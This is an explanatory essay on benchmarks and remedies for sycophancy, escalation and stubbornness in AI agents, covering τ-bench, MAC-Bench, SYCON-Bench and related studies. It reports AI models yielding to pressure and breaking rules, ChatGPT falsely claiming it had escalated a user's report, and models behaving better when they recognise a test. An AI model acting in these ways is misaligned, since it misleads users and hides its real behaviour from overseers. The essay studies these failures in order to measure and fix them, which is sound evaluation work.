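Most agent benchmarks use final-state scoring, which checks whether the files, database or accounts are correct when the run ends. This is an easy and objective way to test whether an agent can do a job. It provides little information about escalation, sycophancy or perseveration, because an agent can show all three and still reach the right result.

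### How τ-bench scores a run

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built the best-known benchmark for customer-service agents. A language model plays the customer and follows a private instruction, such as returning a water bottle and exchanging a chair. The agent has a policy document and tools that read or change a database. There are 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, each written so that only one final database is correct. The score is

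$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}},$$

where $r_{\text{action}}$ is 1 if the final database matches the correct one, and $r_{\text{output}}$ is 1 if the agent's messages contain every required fact, such as the amount "54.04". Otherwise each is 0.

The benchmark also measures reliability. If an agent succeeds in $c$ of $n$ runs of a task, the estimated chance that $k$ runs all succeed is $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. The average of this estimate over all tasks is called pass^k. For a task that an agent solves in 6 of 8 runs, the estimate is 75% for $k=1$, 54% for $k=2$, 21% for $k=4$ and 0% for $k=8$.

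This measure distinguishes agents with the same average score. An agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks and one that solves every task 60% of the time both score 60% on single runs. When all eight runs of a task must succeed, the first still scores 60%, but the second scores less than 2%. GPT-4o, the best model in 2024, fell from 61% on single retail runs to below 25% over eight, so many of its failures were on tasks it could sometimes do. Yao and colleagues ran the agent at temperature 0 and the simulated customer at temperature 1, so much of the variation probably came from the customer's wording.

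### What a pass or a failure can hide

In the earlier example, a customer demands a refund on day 35, but the shop allows refunds only within 14 days. The correct final database contains no refund.

| What the agent does | Final database | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses politely | No refund | Pass |
| Refuses and calls the customer a liar | No refund | Pass |
| Refuses, but says the customer is right and the policy is a disgrace | No refund | Pass |
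| Looks up the same order 25 times, then refuses | No refund | Pass |
| Miscounts the days and pays | Refund | Fail |
| Counts correctly, then gives in to the threats and pays | Refund | Fail |
| Pays because the harness dropped the policy | Refund | Fail |

τ-bench counts only changes to the database, so repeated lookups don't lower the agent's score. However, it stops a run after 30 agent actions, so an agent that wasted forty calls would not finish. Longer benchmarks leave more room for waste. The published charts for Terminal-Bench 3.0, a test of command-line work, extend to 1,250 steps per trial and mark each trial only as a pass, a failure or an error, so forty useless commands would be hard to notice.

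Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may get a full score without succeeding. Their example is an agent that processes a return without the customer's explicit confirmation, which breaks the policy but leaves the database correct.

The three failures in the table have different causes, but each scores 0. When Yao and colleagues read 40 failed GPT-4o runs, they traced 4 to faulty instructions for the simulated customer. They sorted the other 36 into wrong details or information (55%), wrong decisions (25%) and incomplete handling of several requests (19%). These labels describe the error but not its cause, since an agent could make a "wrong decision" because it misread the policy or because it yielded to the customer.

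Removing the policy document is more informative. On airline tasks, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 33.2% to 10.8% without the policy, while GPT-3.5's fell only from 10.8% to 9.6%. GPT-3.5 evidently made little use of the policy even when it had it, so a tester who saw it grant a forbidden refund to an angry customer would have no reason to attribute the refund to the customer's anger.

### The successors to τ-bench

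*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom domain in which the customer also has tools, such as a switch for airplane mode. It also ran the same tasks in a second mode where the agent controls everything. Success was about 20 percentage points lower when the agent had to guide a customer, and comparing the two modes separates failures of reasoning from failures of communication. The customers in the telecom tasks differ only in technical knowledge, so a natural extension would be to add a hostile or flattering customer to the same tasks.

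Sierra, which maintains the series, released the current version, *𝜏³-Bench*, in March 2026. It adds a banking domain with 698 policy documents and a set of voice tests, and corrects errors in the older tasks. Success in the banking domain still depends on the final database "rather than on how polished or convincing the conversation sounds". The voice tests come closest to applying pressure, because the tester can adjust how patient the caller is and how often the caller interrupts. Background noise can also drown out a caller's "yes", so the agent repeatedly asks for the same confirmation. The success rate does not separate this repetition, which has an external cause, from other failures.

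None of the papers or announcements for these versions describes a hostile, flattering or repetitive customer as a test condition, though some tasks give the customer a mood. In the water-bottle task, for example, the customer is in debt and sad. *FraudBench* (2026), which other researchers built in the same style, has a caller who tries to get a bank's agent to do something unsafe. The right response may be to refuse, so the benchmark tests resistance to manipulation, but a fraudster can manipulate an agent without insults or praise.

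A high τ-bench score is therefore good evidence that an agent can do the tasks under ordinary conditions, but almost no evidence of how it behaves under pressure. The score can still serve as the baseline in a test that compares the two. Testers can create the pressure by adding wrong suggestions to the tasks, as Wu and colleagues did with τ²-bench.

### Benchmarks aimed at behaviour

SYCON-Bench tests whether a model keeps its position over five turns. In *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025) ran 17 models through 500 conversations of three kinds: debates in which the model defends an assigned side, questions that assume a stereotype, and questions that assume something false. They report the average number of turns a model holds the expected position ("turn of flip") and, for the debates only, how often it changes sides ("number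 of flips").

The benchmark has no neutral version of these conversations, but it checks knowledge in one scenario. When a model had accepted a false assumption, the researchers asked it directly whether the assumption was true. Depending on the model, 51% to 75% of the answers were correct. The cases with correct answers are good candidates for propensity failures, while the rest may reflect ignorance.

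The Model Temperament Index (*MTI*; Jeong, 2026) also separates ability from tendency, at least in principle. It profiles ten small models on four scales: sensitivity to context, compliance, sociability and resistance to stress. In the opinion test, a model states a view and then faces five scripted objections, from polite disagreement to an attack on its competence. One model changed its view in every scenario and four never did.

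Those zeros are weak evidence of firmness. The reported averages imply ten scenarios per model, and ten runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of 26%. One of the four was also a base model, which had no training to hold a conversation and may have had no stable opinion to abandon. A program detects changes of view by matching keywords, so it can count a concession such as "office work has advantages" as a full reversal. Jeong also calls the turn at which a model first changes its view "Number-of-Flip", which is closer to what Hong and colleagues call turn of flip, so the two papers' Number-of-Flip figures are not comparable.

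In *Beyond Goodhart's Law*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present MAC-Bench, which applies graded social pressure to agents with tools. They turned privacy law, security standards and similar texts into 847 rules that a program can check, then generated workplace tasks in which breaking a rule makes success easier. The pressure ranges from level 0, a neutral request, to level 5, which combines orders from a superior, a deadline and personal stakes. An auditor checks the full log of each run against the rules.

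Without pressure, GPT-5 had a compliance rate of 99.1%, so it was clearly able to follow the rules. The rate fell to 40.2% under authority alone and 35.2% under authority and urgency combined. This rate is an average weighted by each rule's severity, not the share of runs without a violation. Under the combined pressure, GPT-5 still completed 98.2% of tasks, and a final-state benchmark would have reported only that completion rate.

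The cause of the drop is less clear, because higher pressure levels also use longer and more complicated text and there is no length-matched control. Compliance also varied with the harness. GPT-4o complied 72.1% of the time as a single agent and 38.5% of the time in a framework that divides the work among several agents.

MAC-Bench's summary scores can also mislead. Its "Machiavellian Gap" is defined as

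$$\left|(C_0 - C_1) - (S_0 - S_1)\right|,$$

where $C$ is compliance, $S$ is success, and the subscripts 0 and 1 stand for runs without and with pressure. An agent that keeps succeeding while its compliance falls by 60 points has a gap of 60. So does an agent that keeps every rule and accepts 60 points less success. The published leaderboard avoids this by reporting $S_1 - C_1$ instead. But it also multiplies success by compliance, which gives an agent that refuses every forbidden task a score of zero.

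Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in 2025, automates the search for bad behaviour. The tester describes a situation in ordinary language. One model plays the user and simulates the tools, the model under test responds, and a third model rates the transcript. Testers can easily try many kinds of provocation, but they must add a neutral baseline and a check of the model's ability.

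| | τ-bench series | SYCON-Bench | MTI opinion test | MAC-Bench | Petri |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure applied | None by design; impatient callers in voice tests | Disagreement or persuasion in a fixed order | Five scripted objections of increasing force | Authority, urgency, emotional appeals and vagueness, levels 0 to 5 | Whatever the tester describes |
| Number of turns | Up to 30 agent actions in the original | 5 | 5 after the opening question | 1.1 to 4.2 on average, depending on the harness | Varies |
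| Real tools or chat | Working tools on a simulated database | Chat | Chat | Working tools in a simulated company | Tools simulated by a model |
| Neutral baseline | Every run is neutral | No | Only the opening answer | Yes, but with shorter text | Only if the tester adds one |
| Ability controlled for | Partly, in τ²-bench's mode without a customer | Only for false assumptions | Not for opinions | Partly, through level 0 | Only if the tester adds a check |
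| What is scored | Final state and required facts | Turns until a flip, number of flips | Changes of view, by keyword | Task success and rules broken | A model's ratings of the transcript |

None of these combines working tools, insults or flattery, and a baseline of equal length, and neither does the propensity battery described earlier.

### Scores at the limits of the scale

A benchmark can't distinguish models that all score near its maximum. In SYCON-Bench's debates, o3-mini held its position for an average of 4.97 out of 5 turns, so it gave way early in at most three of the 100 debates. The test can't show how much longer the model would have held out, and a better model could score at most 0.03 turns higher.

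Scores near the bottom cause a different problem. On the stereotype questions, Qwen2.5-7B held the expected position for 0.72 turns on average. At least 28% of its conversations must therefore have failed on the first reply, before the user had pushed back. Those failures are not evidence of how it responds to sustained pressure.

τ-bench has moved towards its limit as well. Sierra's *𝜏-voice* puts the best text agents at about 85% in 2026, up from GPT-4o's 61% on retail and 35% on airline tasks in 2024. For a test of pressure, a high neutral score is useful, because it shows that the agents can do the tasks. The score under pressure is the one that needs room to vary.

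### Scripted pressure

A small change in a benchmark's script can affect the results more than the pressure the script is meant to apply. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) audits SycEval, the rebuttal benchmark mentioned at the start. SycEval reports that models yield more when the user objects before the model has answered than when the user objects afterwards. But in its two milder versions, the early objection names an alternative answer, while the late one only asks the model whether it is sure.

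The researchers added the missing condition, a late objection that names an answer. Naming an answer made models follow the user 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points more often. When both early and late objections named an answer, the effect of timing reversed in three of five comparisons, with models yielding less to early objections than to late ones.

Some of the naming effect isn't sycophancy, because the user was sometimes right. When the user named an answer, the rate at which Qwen3-4B accepted a correct one rose from 13.8% to 42.4%, while the rate at which it abandoned its own correct answer fell from 2.0% to 1.0%. A combined score would have counted accepted corrections as sycophancy.

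Even a formatting instruction can change the ranking. Gupta and colleagues moved "answer with the letter only" from the objection to the original question and changed its wording slightly. On the same questions, caving rose by 19.0 points in one model and fell by 7.8 in another. They tested only three small models on one benchmark, so the effects may differ in size elsewhere, but the same problem can arise wherever two conditions differ in more than one way.

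A simulated user that responds to what the model says is more realistic than a fixed script. *SPINE* (2026) has such a user challenge a model for up to 25 turns. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) objects that such conversations resemble cross-examination, and uses shorter ones in which the user sends five messages. It scores sycophancy separately from empathy, so that a model doesn't lose points for acknowledging someone's distress. It also counts refusing to accept good evidence as a failure.

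Adaptive users make comparisons harder, because each model faces a different conversation. FIGS also selects for failures. It made two candidates for each scenario and, where a DeepSeek model failed only one, kept that one. This makes the benchmark more demanding, but its failure rates will be higher than in a random set of similar conversations. Fixed scripts with matched controls are better for finding causes, but they are less likely than adaptive users to reveal failures that nobody thought to script.

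### Simulated users who are too easy

Simulated customers are more patient than real ones. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in τ-bench's 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of runs with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49.0% of its messages were polite and 1.0% were short, compared with 15.3% and 29.0% of people's messages. People also used more accusatory language. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), another study of τ-bench, likewise concludes that simulated users are unreliable substitutes for people.

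This matters especially for tests of provocation, since a simulator trained to be agreeable may soften the insults it is supposed to deliver. Better instructions may not solve the problem. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote one simulator's prompt to match their findings about people, some features improved, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point index. Testers should read a sample of the simulated messages to check that they contain the intended hostility or praise. *τ-Multilingual* (2026), the newest in the series, includes a rubric for auditing its simulated callers.

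The people who played the customer disagreed sharply with the benchmark. They judged 33% of passing runs to be unsuccessful or only partly successful, and 70.6% of failing runs to be successful. The benchmark may still be right, because a customer who receives a forbidden refund has reason to be pleased. Higher satisfaction can even be a sign of sycophancy. A tester needs both measures, plus a separate check of the agent's conduct.

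### Graders that disagree

A benchmark that measures more than the final state usually needs a model to grade the conversation. Hong and colleagues compared GPT-4o's grades with human ones and found 98.4% agreement on debates, where the sides are explicit (Cohen's kappa 0.92), but 86.4% on stereotypes (0.69) and 81.0% on false assumptions (0.63). Gupta and colleagues found a kappa of 0.70 between their grader and the majority vote of four people, who agreed with each other less, with an average pairwise kappa of 0.63. Part of the disagreement therefore comes from the task itself, so a better grading model won't remove it.

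Grading errors matter most when the behaviour is rare. Suppose 10 in 1,000 conversations contain a real escalation. A grader that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the rest would flag 9 real cases and about 20 false ones, so the measured rate would be nearly three times the true one. A person should read every flagged conversation and a random sample of the others.

### Models that recognise a test

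An agent may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026, reports that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being tested. OpenAI also reported fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. The model could have behaved better partly because it recognised the simulation, but these two findings alone don't establish that.

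A benchmark can understate how often an agent escalates if the agent recognises that it is being tested. Suppose an agent recognises 60% of test conversations and never escalates in them, but escalates in 2% of the conversations it takes to be real. The measured rate will be 0.8%, compared with 2% in deployment. Unrealistic users make tests easier to recognise, since few real customers write long, polite messages that include every order number.

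A tester can compare failure rates between runs where the model mentions being tested and runs where it doesn't. This comparison is imperfect because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and the most artificial scenarios may also differ in other ways. Replaying real conversations, with private details removed and the tools simulated, gives the model fewer clues that it is being tested.

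### Rare events

If an agent never escalates in about 300 provocations, its true escalation rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, it would escalate in about ten of every 1,000 such conversations, yet a test of only 20 runs would find no escalation 82% of the time.

| Runs without a failure | Highest compatible rate | Possible incidents in 1,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
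| 30 | 9.5% | 95 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and resemble the conversations the agent will have in use. A hundred runs of each of three scenarios mostly show how the agent handles those three scenarios. Running the model at temperature 0 can also hide failures. If a model would cave in 20% of samples, its most probable reply is still to hold firm, so a test that always takes the most probable reply may report a rate of zero.

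For very rare failures, it makes sense to find an example before estimating how often they occur. An automated auditor such as Petri can try many situations until one produces an escalation. The tester can then run that situation and close variants several hundred times to measure how often the agent escalates, and use real logs to estimate how often users create such situations.

### A checklist for judging a benchmark

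1. Find out whether the benchmark applies the pressure in question. A good score from courteous simulated customers is not evidence about furious ones, and the tests that OpenAI ran before its April 2025 update to GPT-4o did not prevent the release of a flattering model.
2. Look for a neutral version of each item that has the same length and differs in nothing else. If one condition names an answer and the other doesn't, the comparison is unsound.
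3. Check that the benchmark separates tasks the model can solve from tasks it can't, since a single score can rank models wrongly.
4. See whether the score covers the agent's messages and intermediate actions as well as the final state. Wasted calls, insults and undone mistakes should appear somewhere in the results.
5. Make sure that the benchmark penalises both directions of failure, such as caving to false claims and rejecting valid corrections, and reports them separately.
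6. Ask which harness the agent ran in. For a decision about deployment, the test should use the same one.
7. Read twenty transcripts, including some passes. They will show whether the simulated user is believable and whether the grader's labels make sense.
8. Look for agreement between the grader and several people on this particular behaviour, and for the rate of false alarms if the behaviour is rare.
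9. Check whether scores under pressure cluster near the top or bottom of the scale.
10. Find the number of runs and of distinct scenarios, then work out the highest failure rate that a clean result still allows. If that rate would be unacceptable in use, the benchmark is too small to approve the agent.

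## Matching the remedy to the cause

An instruction takes minutes to write, while retraining takes much longer and can disturb behaviour that worked well, so it makes sense to start with the quickest and least disruptive remedy that fits the diagnosis. Where even one mistake would be serious, and a program can check the decision, the engineer can also add a rule that works whatever the cause. For example, a refund tool that rejects any order older than 14 days will stop a wrongful refund whether the agent miscounts the days, gives in to a furious customer or never sees the policy.

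### When the agent can't do the task

If the agent also fails without pressure, more reasoning is the first remedy to try, because it stopped two models from adopting any wrong answers on reasoning questions. It is less likely to help when a model is confident in a mistake. *Delusions of Large Language Models* (2025) found that self-reflection and fine-tuning had limited success against confident factual errors in open-weight models, and suggests external verification instead, such as looking up documents.

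An agent can verify a claim by running tests, calculating a date or searching a policy, but it may trust the tool too much. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) took questions that four frontier models had answered correctly and added a claim supporting a wrong answer. The models adopted the wrong answer far more often when the claim came from an apparently credible source than when it came from the user, and the result of a lookup tool was especially persuasive. A tester should therefore give the agent some wrong tool results and check whether it notices that they conflict with other evidence.

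Fact-checking also doesn't control which facts an agent selects. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates a user who updates beliefs by the rules of probability. In each round the bot has two true pieces of data, and each one favours the truth with probability 3/5. A bot that looks for data favouring the user's false belief will find some in $1 - (3/5)^2 = 64\%$ of rounds, while a random choice would favour the false belief in 40%. Restricting the bot to facts made delusional spirals rarer in the simulations but did not eliminate them.

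Splitting a task into smaller steps helps when each step has its own check. An agent that makes a mistake in 5% of steps finishes a ten-step task correctly about 60% of the time ($0.95^{10}$). If checks let it find and repair four out of five mistakes, the error rate per step falls to 1% and it finishes correctly about 90% of the time ($0.99^{10}$).

When the agent still can't do the task reliably, it should hand the case to a person. If a wrongful refund costs the shop $80 and a human review costs $4, a reliable review pays for itself whenever the agent's chance of being wrong exceeds 5%. The agent also needs a working way to reach that person. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analysed the transcripts of Allan Brooks, whom ChatGPT had encouraged for nearly a month to believe that the world's fate was in his hands. When Brooks wanted to report this to OpenAI,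 ChatGPT falsely promised to escalate the conversation for internal review. A tester should therefore check that a hand-over reaches someone, rather than rely on the agent's report of it.

### Instructions against mere agreement

When sycophancy is a propensity failure, a short instruction can greatly reduce it. *The Silicon Mirror* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on 437 adversarial questions about common misconceptions. Telling the model to be truthful reduced sycophantic answers from 42 (9.6%) to 9 (2.1%), and a more elaborate control system reduced them to 6 (1.4%). The difference of three answers between the two remedies could be chance. On a Gemini model, the elaborate system cut the rate from 46.0% to 14.2%, which is still substantial.

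*The Granularity Gap* (2026) compared a short instruction with a longer reasoning protocol in eight variants of Gemini. The instruction banned flattery and agreement with anything false or baseless. It left less sycophancy than the protocol in seven of the eight variants, and the average scores were 1.16 for the instruction and 1.42 for the protocol. The paper's explanation is that long reasoning gives a model room to rationalise agreement. A short instruction may also be easier to follow.

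Neither result shows how well an instruction works with a user who holds delusional beliefs. Aquilina and colleagues measured how much various interventions lowered delusion rates, but *DelusionEval* (2026) notes that they used simulated conversations and no real user data.

How long an instruction keeps working matters as much as its first effect. Luthra (2026), in *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, had models talk with a simulated delusional user and, in the fourth turn, told them to be honest. The models pushed back, then returned to affirming the user's claims within a few turns. The same happened when Luthra told the models that they had made the user more confident, or asked them to assess themselves. A test that scored only the next reply would have counted all of these interventions as successes.

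The models criticised the same claims correctly when shown them in isolation, which points to a propensity failure. Luthra suspects that the model's own earlier praise outweighs a brief correction, but did not test this, and most of the interventions ran on one model, Claude Haiku 5.5. The user may also contribute. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analysed real conversations and found that chatbots and users reinforced each other's delusional statements, so a user who still holds the belief is likely to bring it up again. An engineer could try repeating the instruction with every new message, or removing the agent's earlier praise from the context.

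### Removing the cue

The harness can also hide what triggers the agreement. Associated Press (2026) describes a working paper from the UK's AI Security Institute in which a chatbot was less likely to be sycophantic if it first turned the user's statement into a question. For example, "My plan can't fail" would become "Could this plan fail?"

*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a model a tool for consulting a copy of itself that doesn't see the biasing information. In a quarrel between roommates about washing up, for example, the copy would read both positions without learning which one is the user's. The paper's sycophancy test has 60 such disputes. In its experiments on correcting bias, both models mostly left the final decision to the blinded copy, which brought their decisions into line with those of a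 model that had never seen the information. The method suits judgements about people and plans, where the right answer can't be looked up.

Telling a model that the user won't see or judge its answer seems less useful for factual questions, and probably won't stop it from adopting the user's false claims. Shapira and colleagues told models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false belief swayed the models by a similar amount in both conditions.

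### Training an agent to choose its response

Training may be necessary when a tendency keeps returning despite instructions. One approach is to add examples of excellent disagreement to the preference data. Ranaldi and Pucci (2026), in *Learning Multilingual Agentic Policy to Control Sycophancy*, instead train a model to choose a type of response before writing it. The model can ask for clarification, counter the user's claim or align with the user. In simplified notation, a conversation earns the reward

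$$R = \eta A - \alpha n_{\text{ask}} - \beta n_{\text{counter}} - \gamma s,$$

where $A$ is 1 if the final answer is correct, $n_{\text{ask}}$ and $n_{\text{counter}}$ count the questions and objections, and $s$ is 1 if the answer endorses the user's suggestion. The cost $\beta$ applies only when the user has pushed no view, and $\gamma$ only when the user has.

Suppose $\eta = 1$, $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, and the user pushes a wrong answer. Agreeing earns −0.5, countering with the right answer earns 1, and asking one question first earns 0.8. Countering with a different wrong answer earns 0, which still beats agreeing. The reward can therefore make a model that doesn't know the answer look less sycophantic without making it more accurate.

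During training, the program samples several conversations for each question under different weights and groups them by their sequence of actions. It picks the sequence with the highest average reward, then the best conversation within that group, and trains the model to imitate it. A second policy learns to predict suitable weights from the user's message, so nobody has to set them when the model is in use.

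Ranaldi and Pucci tested three open-weight models. On MMLU-Redux, a general-knowledge test, the share of answers that followed a misleading suggestion fell from 44% to 12% for Llama-3-8B, from 41% to 8% for Qwen3-8B and from 50% to 9% for Gemma3-12B. Llama's accuracy when given misleading suggestions rose from 44.8% to 64.5%, slightly above the 61.4% it reached with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies.

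The size of the improvement is uncertain because the paper's figures conflict. The paper reports that the method fixed an average of 29.8% of Gemma's sycophantic answers, but the rates before and after training imply at least 69% on each of the six tests, if both calculations use the same questions.

The weights change the model's choices. On requests with false premises, Llama began by aligning with the user in 84% of conversations when neither questions nor agreement carried a penalty. When the penalty was low for questions and high for agreement, it began by countering the user in 68% of conversations. Although the title includes the word "agentic", these models had no tools or long tasks, so the method still needs to be tested on agents that have them.

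Another gap is that users in these experiments never suggested the correct answer when a question had one. If training included correct suggestions and $\gamma$ were 1.5, accepting one would earn $1 - 1.5 = -0.5$, while rejecting it and keeping a wrong answer would earn 0. The model would then learn to reject correct suggestions.

Developers also use written standards of behaviour to create training examples and grade replies. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, includes a rule against sycophancy. Such a document affects a model only through training or instructions, so its separate effect is hard to measure. Raters can still use it to decide cases they would otherwise judge by taste, such as whether an agent may praise weak work to comfort its author.

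### Repairing the harness

In the small-model experiments on loops, describing a failed call without quoting it and blocking the exact call each reduced repetition, but neither helped the agent finish more tasks. Both fixes are easy to apply, but they don't give the agent a useful next step.

A stop condition should specify what happens after the agent stops. An agent told to "give up after three failures" while moving a company's files could leave half of them in the new folder. A better instruction is "After three failures with the same error, undo the unfinished move and send the owner the error message," which leaves the files usable and helps the owner diagnose the failure.

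Limits on authority work best outside the model. The harness can compare a sender's account with a list of people who may approve an action, and refuse the tool call if the sender is not on it. A persistent stranger may persuade the model, but the harness will still refuse the call. The harness can also make the personality file read-only for the agent and record every change the owner makes. The email reset and the matplotlib attack show why such limits are worth having. Neither case includes a run with the limits in place, so it is unknown how much they would help.

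An agent may also need a way to leave an abusive conversation. In August 2025 Anthropic let Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 end conversations in its chat apps as a last resort, after repeated attempts to redirect an abusive user had failed. The user could start a new conversation immediately, and Anthropic told the models not to use the feature when someone might be at risk of harming themselves or others.

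An agent in the middle of a task needs a more careful way to leave a conversation. The harness could stop accepting the user's messages, let the agent finish or undo its current step, and notify the owner. A tester should count how often the agent stays with abusive users, and also how often it leaves users who are merely angry, such as a customer who swears about a parcel that arrived broken and may still deserve a refund.

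### When an agent becomes too stubborn

An agent trained not to cave may reject valid corrections. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured both behaviours in four open-weight models. If the model's first answer was correct, the user suggested a wrong one and asked whether the model was sure. If the first answer was wrong, the model received a note with evidence for the right one. The researchers then used DPO to train each model to resist pressure, to accept evidence, or both. These are the changes for Llama-3.1-8B on two of the four datasets, in percentage points:

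| Dataset | Training | Gives up a correct answer | Corrects a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact verification | Resist pressure | −32.9 | −53.7 |
| Fact verification | Both | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| Little-known facts | Resist pressure | −41.9 | +9.6 |
| Little-known facts | Both | −46.9 | +13.5 |

Training models to resist pressure reduced caving in 12 of 16 combinations of model and dataset. In nine of those 12, it also made the model less willing to accept at least one form of evidence. Training models both to resist pressure and to accept evidence helped, but it failed to improve both behaviours in seven of the 16 combinations. The trade-off is common, but the results on little-known facts show that it can be avoided.

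Instructions can have the same side effect. Shapira and colleagues tested prompts that warned models only about deferring to the user. The models also became less willing to accept claims from experts, textbooks and tools, and the two declines were closely correlated (0.87 for the frontier models). The same problem arises when comparing models. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion in 21% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 78%, but half of these suggestions were correct. When a more credible source made the suggestion, the rates were 27% and 98%. Someone choosing between the models on the first pair of figures alone would miss that Opus 5 also resists well-supported corrections.

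Caving and accepting correction depend partly on the same weights inside a model. Shapira and colleagues used examples of sycophancy to choose 1,000 of the billions of weights in each of two open-weight models, then set those weights to zero. This reduced caving and left general performance almost unchanged, but the models also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources.

This need not conflict with the steering experiments of Vennemeyer and colleagues, in which agreement with false claims and agreement with true ones were largely separate. The models in those experiments had already learned the facts, so they could agree with a true claim without changing their answer, whereas accepting a correction requires a change.

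### Measuring both errors

To measure caving and stubbornness together, a tester can send an agent 100 wrong corrections after right answers and 100 right corrections after wrong answers. Suppose the tester compares the original agent with one trained to stand firm and one instructed to check the user's evidence. The numbers are invented:

| Agent | Accepts wrong corrections | Accepts right corrections | Total errors in 200 |
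|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 | 85 | 55 |
| Trained to stand firm | 10 | 45 | 65 |
| Told to check evidence | 15 | 80 | 35 |

A test with only wrong corrections would rank the firm agent first, although it makes the most errors overall. To see whether a remedy improved the agent's judgement or just made it harder to persuade, the tester can calculate

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(\text{share of right corrections accepted}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{share of wrong corrections accepted}),$$

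where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. A higher $d'$ means that the agent distinguishes better between right and wrong corrections. It is 1.29 for the original agent, 1.16 for the firm one and 1.88 for the one that checks evidence. Training made the second agent more reluctant to change its mind without improving its judgement, while the instruction improved the third agent's judgement.

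The best choice also depends on how often users are right. If a share $q$ of corrections is valid, the original agent's error rate is $0.40(1-q) + 0.15q$ and the firm agent's is $0.10(1-q) + 0.55q$. The firm agent makes fewer errors only when $q$ is below 43%. A shop should also consider that a wrongful refund and a wrongly rejected complaint may cost it different amounts.

The two sets of corrections should match in tone, length and confidence. Some wrong corrections should also come with evidence that fails when the agent checks it. Ma and colleagues supplied only accurate evidence, so a model that believed every reference note would have done well on their measure of updating. An agent may also be acting sensibly when it rejects a true claim that it has no evidence for. Shapira and colleagues recommend judging an update by the evidence available at the time, because an unsupported claim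 can turn out to be true by luck.

### What a remedy reveals about the cause

A remedy's success is evidence about the cause only if the remedy works better on one cause than on another. Suppose a tester considers capability and propensity failures equally likely, and an instruction to resist pressure fixes 80% of propensity failures and 20% of capability failures. If the instruction works, the probability of a propensity failure rises from 50% to 80%. If the instruction also makes the agent more careful, and so fixes 60% of capability failures instead of 20%, success raises the probability only to 57%. The refund tool's 14-day rule stops the wrongful refund whatever the cause, so its success is almost no evidence about the cause.

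Self-blinding is a better diagnostic than more reasoning because the blinded copy is the same model and gains no new ability. If the copy judges a dispute fairly without knowing which side the user is on, the original's bias towards the user is probably a propensity failure. More reasoning is harder to interpret because it can improve an agent's ability and weaken its tendency to agree at the same time.

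A remedy can also fail when the model has the ability it needs. Luthra's instructions lost their effect in later turns although the models could criticise the claims, so a tester who relied on those turns would have wrongly concluded that the models were unable to. Before drawing that conclusion, the tester should try the instruction in a fresh conversation and repeat it at every turn.

Chance can make a useless remedy look effective, especially if the tester reruns only the cases that failed. If an agent wrongly pays each furious customer 40% of the time, it will correctly refuse in about 60% of reruns even without a remedy. The tester should rerun the same cases with and without the remedy, then repeat the comparison on new cases, since an instruction written to fix particular transcripts may not work on others.
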